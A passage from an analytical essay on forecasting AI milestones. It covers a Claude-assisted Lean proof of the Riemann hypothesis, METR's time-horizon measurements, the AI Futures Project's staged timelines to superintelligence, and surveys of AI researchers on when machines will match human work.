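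Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also ran his own check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. He used Claude Code to run the check, but Lean's kernel and a second, independent kernel, rather than Claude, verified the proofs. He published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the check.

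Any remaining mistake would have to be one that all of these programs missed, or lie in a statement that experts have examined carefully. Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics, claimed to have found a fatal flaw, and her posts spread widely. But Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the experts' checks have held up. It is reasonable to treat the theorem as proved.

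### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Almost everything known about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work comes from Alpöge's note, which Zvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement for functions that resemble whole numbers but are easier to handle, using a technique from calculus that whole numbers don't allow. Alpöge writes that he was trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, that he "guided us to the right situation", and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof replaces the calculus technique with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

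Alpöge also admits that he hasn't mastered the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which he warns that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". This supports his account of who did what, since he could hardly have supplied steps that he can't explain. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the announcement didn't say which version he used. Outsiders can't tell how many of his suggestions were essential without seeing the record of their exchanges.

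Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. On that description, the proof fails Kitano's test of autonomy because an expert guided the work. It comes much closer to meeting the 2009 wording, which didn't require the machine to work alone. The August experiment involved hardly any guidance but produced a much smaller result. To find out whether Claude could have proved the hypothesis by itself, a forecaster would need someone like Sumner to ask it for a proof, with no mathematician involved.

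Mathematicians disagree about who should get credit for such work. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the Fields medallist Tim Gowers thinks no human should get credit for the unit distance solution itself, though he observed that the model used difficult mathematics that people had produced. AI companies also list authors differently. OpenAI signs recent papers with its own name and lists no people, Anthropic has named Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. Credit is not much use to a forecaster, because if the milestone required a machine to be listed as the author, a company could reach it sooner by changing its byline.

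### Whether an unread proof is a great discovery

Many mathematicians accept that the theorem is true but object to the proof or how it was released. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques OpenAI's October proof had used, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that Alpöge's proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville called what Alpöge had released "garbled". Both remarks appear in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who often works with AI, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

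De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition the Lean code isn't yet a proof. This makes the discovery depend on what readers do later. If someone writes a clear exposition in 2028, the same 17 million lines will become a proof without changing. It seems better to say that Alpöge and Claude have established a truth and that other people still have to explain it. But prize committees care about explanation, so the complaint is relevant to whether the result is of Nobel quality.

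Work on explaining the proof has moved quickly. On 23 November Alpöge said that he had been joking when he claimed that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two days later Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines of code, according to the news article *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). More than 99% of the original was therefore unnecessary. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it doesn't prove. Other people have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with a lot of help from AI, but no human has independently reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

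There is little disagreement about the proof's importance. Hundreds of papers explore what follows if the hypothesis is true, and all those consequences now hold. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, thinks the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understand it. Keating's first impression was that it used completely different ideas from the October proof, so it may contain the new concepts that OpenAI's proof lacked.

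The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and at least two years to pass after publication. It can't award the money before late 2028, so a forecasting question tied to the prize would resolve at least two years after the discovery. The table shows where the main claims stood at the end of November 2026.

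| Claim | Announced by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | OpenAI, May | Gowers treats it as solved |
| More of zeta's zeros lie on Riemann's line than earlier proofs guaranteed | Anthropic, August | A partial result, which the full proof overtakes |
| Navier–Stokes can break down under an outside force | OpenAI, September | Understanding AI counts it as solved; too recent for the Clay prize |
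| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI, October | Number theorists have worked through the proof |
| The rest of OpenAI's October manuscripts | OpenAI, October | Many have Lean proofs; the others may contain errors |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | Announced; too recent for the Clay prize |
| Riemann hypothesis, and the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions | Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | Lean proof passed every check; the human-readable account is incomplete |
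| Riemann hypothesis by a different route, without AI | Alessandro Masullo, 20 November | Unfinished draft of about 940 pages, which Masullo says isn't fit to submit |
| Extension to further zeta functions | Axiom Math, 29 November | Code compiles but assumes three published theorems, whose wording somebody must still check |

Hardly anyone had predicted the Riemann proof. Maynard told Scientific American in August that there was "no pathway" from Claude's partial result to the hypothesis. About five weeks before the announcement, Tao suggested 2050. A week before it, forecasters on Metaculus gave a date around 2035, though Zvi notes that many of them rarely update their answers. Maynard was right that the methods he had seen wouldn't work, but Claude and Alpöge used a different one. A milestone based on discovery depends on when somebody will find a new approach, and experts are much worse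 at estimating that than at estimating how far a known approach will go.

### Whether mathematics can stand in for the laboratory

The argument for treating mathematics as a test of scientific ability is that a hard proof requires much of what a scientist does: guessing what might be true, trying an approach, noticing why it fails and connecting work from distant fields. There is also no measurement error, and a machine can't pass by sounding convincing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test". Much of laboratory science fits that description, since an experiment can show, for example, whether a drug shrinks a tumour.

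Most laboratory tests are slow. Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a one in a thousand chance of success. A system that makes 2,400 attempts has a 91% chance of solving it, while a laboratory that can run only twenty experiments a year has a 2% chance in the first year. In mathematics, software can reject a bad idea almost as soon as a system proposes it, so the system can succeed by trying an enormous number. A chemist with the same odds per idea would need better judgement about which ideas to try.

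A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed proof. If a cell culture dies, the hypothesis may be wrong, or someone may have contaminated the dish. When a proof fails, the proof checker Lean identifies the step that doesn't follow. AlphaFold's success fits this pattern, because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures that its makers could quickly test predictions against. In fields without such a collection, someone has to do the experiments first.

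Formal checking doesn't help with choosing questions either. Everyone knew that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to judge that. Much of the best science consists of recognizing that an odd result others have ignored deserves attention, and no checker can confirm that judgment at the time. This is one reason Nobel committees wait so long. Proofs are therefore good evidence that machines can solve hard problems once people have stated them exactly, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine could run a laboratory for ten years and discover something worth a prize.

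### Whether a great discovery shows general intelligence

A great discovery, like a good exam mark, is much better evidence of broad ability in a person than in a machine. AlphaFold contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it can't answer a question in English. If a narrow program can do the decisive step in a discovery, the Nobel milestone could arrive long before human-level AI, and a forecaster would be wrong to treat the milestone as a sign of human-level AI.

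Claude is a much better candidate because it is a general-purpose language model that also writes software and holds conversations, and because the proof drew on many branches of number theory. Some of the abilities involved, such as keeping a long project on course and recognising a hopeless approach, are useful almost everywhere. If Claude can also use them in other work, the Riemann proof is a sign of broad progress.

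Whether they do carry over is unknown. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This could happen because developers can train a model on millions of proofs that a computer checks instantly, but have no way to grade wedding plans on that scale. The rejected machine-learning results also suggest that success in mathematics may not extend to other work, but they are weak evidence because there are only two of them and Kirgis and colleagues used an older model than the best now available.

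The evidence for general ability would be stronger if one system made important discoveries in several unrelated fields, including at least one where it had to choose the question and wait months for an experiment. Nobody could train a system to do this by having it practise against a proof checker. A forecaster who takes the Nobel milestone to mean this should give it a much later date than one who would accept a theorem, and both readings fit the wording of the 2009 survey.

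## Superhuman intelligence: better than which humans, at what

A machine that did Nobel-quality science would match the best human scientists but not surpass them. The most demanding milestone in the 2009 survey was AI that surpasses the human level. About nine of the 21 respondents seem to have answered "never". They were obviously not thinking of pocket calculators, which had outperformed everyone at long division for decades, but the wording doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform, at what, or by how much.

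### From one task to nearly all of them

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. It won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything except play chess. Its win showed that a machine could play championship chess without anything close to general intelligence, which many people had expected it to need. Programs have since overtaken the best human players at Go and poker, but those programs also couldn't do ordinary work such as a clerk's job.

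A machine that is far better than people at part of a job can also speed up the whole job only so much. Suppose a research project has five steps that take people a month each, and a machine does four of them instantly. People still need a month for the fifth, so the project goes five times faster, and improving the machine at its four steps would not shorten the project further.

Writers who discuss superhuman AI usually mean something much broader. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, in a passage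 Müller and Bostrom quote, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is slightly weaker than Good's, because "virtually" allows a superintelligence to be worse than people at a few things.

Müller and Bostrom's survey question was even weaker, because it required the machine to surpass people only in most professions. The table lists these definitions, along with Amodei's "powerful AI", roughly from weakest to strongest.

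| Milestone | Better than whom | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's victory | The world champion | Chess | Enough to win a match |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Any margin |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey question | Every human | Most professions | Greatly |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
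| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Any human, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |

An organisation is harder to outperform than any of its members. No engineer could design an airliner alone, and a machine that beat every engineer at that engineer's job still couldn't replace the firm if only one copy of it ran at a time. But software is easy to copy. In the August experiment on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Whether a machine outperforms an organisation therefore depends on how clever each copy is, how many copies its owner can afford to run, and how well they work together. Bostrom counts a large, well-coordinated collection of lesser minds as one possible form of superintelligence.

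### Why tests stop working near the human ceiling

An exam can only measure how well answers match its key. If the key to a 100-question exam has two wrong answers, a machine that answers every question correctly scores 98, and one that reproduces the key's mistakes scores 100. Human graders can recognise an answer better than their own if they can check it, as with a proof, but they might mistake a superhuman judgement about which line of research to pursue for an error. In chess, people can still tell which of two superhuman programs is better by having them play each other, but most work has no equivalent test.

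METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raises the ceiling on measured ability by reporting a model's "time horizon" instead of the percentage of tasks it gets right. The time horizon is the length of task the model can handle, measured in human working time.

1. Skilled people do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
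3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve passes 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The time the model takes doesn't enter into it. A model with a horizon of two hours might finish a two-hour task in five minutes, or fail in five minutes.

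In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) gives the same model a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the two figures would fit the curve with β equal to 1. The model would then have an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 4 hours, a 50% chance for a task of 16 hours (two working days) and a 20% chance for one of 64 hours.

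METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May, because too few of those tasks were that long. Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and none longer, and β is still 1. A model that solves eight of the ten has an estimated horizon of 64 hours. If it solves nine, the estimate more than doubles, to 144 hours. If it solves all ten, the tasks set no upper limit on its horizon.

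Adding longer tasks helps only up to a point. To get a single human time for a month-long task, METR would have to pay for a month of skilled work. Teams usually do year-long projects, so someone would have to decide whose hours count. A task that no human can do has no human time to record. A time horizon can therefore measure models somewhat beyond the typical worker, up to the limit of what humans can do, but it can't measure how far a superintelligence would exceed everyone.

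On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months.

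Models did much worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from human graders, who could in principle have overlooked ideas better than their own, but the models' poor scoring of other people's arguments makes that explanation less plausible.

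### A ladder of stages

No single test covers the whole range from human-level to superhuman AI, so some forecasters divide it into stages and estimate a date for each. The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about the near future in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since explained that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

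The definitions below come from the group's model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and its 2026 updates: AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026).

| Stage | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | If it had to choose, the leading AI company would dismiss its human programmers before it gave up AI for coding | Medians in August: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
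| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI | November: every author thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | November: 35–65% before 2028 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks" | November: about a year away in one simple model, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion |

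The definitions of AC and SAR use a choice between two workforces instead of a test. This avoids the human ceiling, because a company could prefer the machines by any margin. It also takes account of everything the job involves, including the parts that nobody knows how to benchmark. But no company will ever face the choice, because a firm with AI systems that do research well can keep its human researchers too. People will have to guess which workforce the firm would have preferred, so it is hard to settle a bet with these stages, although they are easy to put into a model of AI progress.

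The ladder also shows that "superhuman" can mean different things. An SAR would surpass the best research team in the world, but only in AI research, so it might still be a poor lawyer. TED-AI covers virtually all cognitive work, but the April update's definition only requires it to match the top experts, while the November post describes it as better than them.

In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland were still very uncertain about when even the lowest stage, AC, would be reached. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of reaching it by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070.

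The August update also explains why the group had been looking for alternatives to METR's time horizon. It isn't clear what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. If the uplift is now u, the quantity u − 1 doubles every d months, and AC corresponds to an uplift of U, then AC arrives in

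d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for AC. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to November 2027. If the uplift in August were only 1.04, roughly the lowest figure he considers possible, AC would arrive in the spring of 2030. The evidence available in August was therefore compatible with dates two and a half years apart.

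### What changed in November

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The investigation used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace of 1 gives about 1.7, which matches the AI Futures Project's conclusion that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level.

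Increasing overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in what each researcher gets done, because researchers also wait for experiments to run, and faster coding doesn't shorten the wait. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but METR's estimate for the company as a whole is under 2 times.

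Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate with several ways of predicting when SAR will arrive.

| Method | Median date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
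| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. Most use data about Anthropic, and some of that data comes from its employees' opinions of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual or its employees overrate their productivity, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

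SAR can't come before AC, at least on the fuller definition in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. An SAR must be able to do all the programming on a frontier AI project and match a top research team's judgement about what to investigate, how to design experiments and what the results mean. So anyone who thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027 must give AC at least an even chance of arriving by the end of that year. Lifland's median for AC was January 2030 in August, so it must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

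That is a large change to make because of one report. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either AI is accelerating research much faster than forecast or the measurement is too high, and a forecaster who trusted the August model should take the second possibility seriously. 凤凰网 reports that when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be too small to matter much. The 80% figure, which METR calls a guess, is even harder to check because Anthropic had most of the supporting evidence redacted from the public report.

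The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Amodei has called for frontier companies to slow it deliberately. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Huang and President Trump disagreed. A forecaster who expects such a slowdown should give later dates even if she accepts everything else in the update.

### How long from human-level to superhuman

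Good's argument suggests that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly, but that depends on whether improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first human-level AI takes 12 months to design its successor. If each generation then takes half as long as the one before, ten generations take just under two years. If each takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first, ten generations take about 16 years.

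Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI, which they defined as matching a typical human in most professions, would exist at some point. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterward. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
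| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |

People at the AGI conferences made up the largest group and raised the overall median. The most-cited authors gave only a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. The mean answer for thirty years was 62%, well below the median of 75%, so some respondents must have given very low figures.

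Forecasters on Metaculus expected a much shorter gap. In November 2025, their median was 36.4 months from the first weak AGI to the first superintelligence, with a range from about 10 to 164 months (Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, 2020). The difference could easily come from who was asked or when, since Müller and Bostrom's survey predates large language models.

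The Metaculus figures don't fit together well. In the same month, forecasters gave a median of November 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for "the first general AI system", which must meet stricter criteria. Adding the 36-month gap to the first date puts superintelligence near the end of 2030, about two and a half years before the general system. Medians don't always add up, and only 332 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,800 for the general system. The criteria for the general system also include a robotics task, so a superintelligence without a robot body could fail to meet them. Still, many forecasters had probably never compared their answers to the two questions.

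The time from "human-level" to superhuman AI depends heavily on which milestone counts as human-level. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do most professions at a typical human's level in 2029, to match top experts at virtually all cognitive work in 2032, and to become superintelligent in 2034. The same forecast gives a gap of nine years counting from 2025, when language models began winning short Turing tests, five years counting from the level of typical professionals, and two counting from the level of top experts.

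Under a very strict definition of human-level AI, superintelligence could even come first, because AI abilities are uneven. The models of late 2026 have helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models designed. By the time a machine can match people at the last few human tasks, it will probably be far ahead of them at most others. If human-level AI has to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, as in the definition of HLMI that later researchers used in their surveys, a machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's standard for superintelligence, greatly surpassing every human in most professions, before it counted as human-level.

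The time from a milestone to superintelligence also depends on whether the milestone includes the ability to improve AI. Passing a short Turing test does almost nothing to speed up research, so progress from there depends on how fast people work. From SAR onwards, the machines would do the research themselves. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at up to 65%. If they are right, the two would be only months apart.

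### Naam's objection: benchmark hours and office hours

Naam, who writes about technology, argues that the forecasts rely on an inflated picture of what AI can do. He points out that benchmark designers need tasks that software can mark, which favours tidy problems over the problems people have at work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI succeeds at research tasks inside their own companies. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. For the OpenAI result, Naam raised the company's own figure to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and broken tools.

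He compares these with what benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with each gain of about five ECI points. Converting the models' ECI scores at this rate gives task lengths of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long. Some published estimates are higher still. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used AECI to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

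Naam was right to adjust OpenAI's figure, because an 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to impossible tasks. The model from earlier had a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If 15% of its tasks are impossible for anyone, the 80% horizon drops to 1 hour, while the 50% horizon drops only to about 11 hours. If more than 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam says the uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much, but an error of a few percentage points could change the 16-minute figure substantially.

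Part of the gap comes from timing different people. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A researcher at OpenAI is such an expert, so a task that would take her 16 minutes could count as up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applies, benchmarks overstate what models can do by a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google. At one doubling every four months, models would make up a factor of four in eight months.

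Naam answers that the gap isn't closing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts. This is his most important evidence, because a constant gap would only delay the forecasts, while a growing one suggests that progress on benchmarks isn't carrying over to ordinary research. But it covers only four months at one company. Researchers may also have given the models messier work as they came to trust them, which would hold the success rate down even if the models were improving quickly.

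Other evidence from late 2026 supports Naam's view that AI does better on benchmarks than at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The length of a task may not be the main obstacle, though. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes models completing very large software engineering tasks when the results were easy to check. The models failed in METR's evaluations, which had no such check, so a single task length in hours can't represent both results.

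The best reply on behalf of the AI Futures Project is that AI can speed up research without being reliable. Suppose a task takes a researcher an hour, and she needs five minutes to hand it to an AI and check the result. If the AI succeeds half the time and she does the remaining tasks herself, she spends an average of 35 minutes per task and works 1.7 times as fast. She would benefit even if the AI's 80% horizon were only a few minutes. METR found a similar pattern at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and most of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. The November forecasts depend much more on that acceleration than on the length of the tasks an AI can do alone.

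This reply has a weakness of its own, because METR measured the acceleration with AECI, which is also built from benchmarks. Most of the tests behind it have clear goals and easily verified results. Rodriguez's summary for 80,000 Hours, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, therefore limits the finding to tasks that are easy to measure. If benchmark scores are rising faster than usefulness, as Naam believes, Anthropic's real progress has sped up by less than 1.9 times. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the public can't check its reasons because of the redactions.

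Naam has shown that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two days of an employee's work. But AI research could still be accelerating, because a short horizon is compatible with a large speed-up. The *AI 2027* scenario looks far too fast when Naam compares it with task lengths at OpenAI, but five months too slow when Lifland and colleagues compare it with the pace of progress at Anthropic. Results on real work could help decide between these assessments. If AI is nearly doubling the pace of useful progress, new models should soon start meeting Epoch's employee standard, and OpenAI's 80% horizon should grow much faster than it did between June and October.

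## Jobs and tasks as the yardstick, and how wording moves the date

Since 2012, most large surveys of AI researchers have defined human-level AI by the work it could do. Earlier polls barely defined it. None of the 67 computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 expected "intelligence at adult human level" within five years. One per cent chose ten years, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, and Michie doesn't explain in his brief account what the others answered.

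In 2006, researchers at AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, voted on when machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom obtained the results from the organisers. Of 123 voters, 50 answered "never". The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and only 15 of 110 answered "never". Many voters therefore seem to have objected to the phrase "every other aspect" rather than to the idea that machines could think. Someone who believes that no machine can feel grief has to answer "never" to the first question, however much work they expect machines to do.

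For their survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition that wouldn't put off any group of respondents. They defined the milestone by behaviour, as matching a typical human in most professions, and called it high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they thought it provoked resistance, and terms such as "AGI" and "singularity" because people associated them with particular camps.

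A job has other advantages over a test. It combines many abilities, so a narrow program is less likely to succeed by exploiting the format, and employers already have ways of judging whether somebody does it well. Only seven of the 170 respondents ticked "never" for the 50% question. The wording can't fully explain that low number, since 72 of the respondents had attended conferences on AGI.

In 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* made this definition of HLMI much stricter by requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The last column of the table gives answers to a separate question about when machines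 could do every occupation.

| Survey taken | Sample | Definition of HLMI | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 of 549 people in four groups | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | Not asked |
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 2138 |
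| 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | As in 2016 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted | As in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six, after 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations | As in 2016 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last four surveys share a definition, so their dates show how opinion changed. The 50% year for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came 18 years earlier over the next two surveys. The 2040 in the first row is close to the 2042 in the last, but Müller and Bostrom's respondents were dating an easier milestone and were surveyed about twelve years earlier.

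### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

In the surveys since 2016, most respondents have answered questions about HLMI and a smaller group about full automation of labour (FAOL), which applies the same standard to occupations instead of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey's definition of FAOL, which refers to an occupation as a "task", supports this reading.

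By the rule for nested milestones, FAOL's 50% year then can't be later than HLMI's. But it was 77 years later in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. In 2016 respondents expected to wait 2.7 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI, and in 2024 they expected to wait 4.1 times as long.

The conflict is serious in the 2023 answers. Respondents gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which roughly matches a constant chance of 0.75% a year. At that rate, FAOL has a 16% chance of arriving by 2047, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance. Both forecasts can be right only if, in at least two-thirds of the futures where machines can do every task by 2047, they still can't do every occupation.

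Such a low yearly chance also makes the 50% year unstable. Raising the yearly chance from 0.5% to 0.75% brings the 50% year forward from about 139 years away to 92. That shift of about 47 years is nearly as large as the change in FAOL's date between 2022 and 2023, so a small change in opinion can look like a large one.

Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any respondent contradicted himself. But the survey assigns questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* by Katja Grace, who led all four surveys. Two large random groups should give similar dates if they understand the milestones in the same way.

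*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without choosing between them. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a small gap but not one this large, because bringing a 50% chance down to 16% would require respondents to expect a disruption that prevents FAOL in about two-thirds of futures.

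Respondents may also have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks do not. The 2016 survey provides good evidence against this as the main cause, because it also asked about individual jobs. The table gives the years until a 50% chance, by where respondents took their first degree.

| Studied in | Surgeon | Every task (HLMI) | AI researcher | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
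| Asia | 31 | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 41 | 74 | 124 | 169 |

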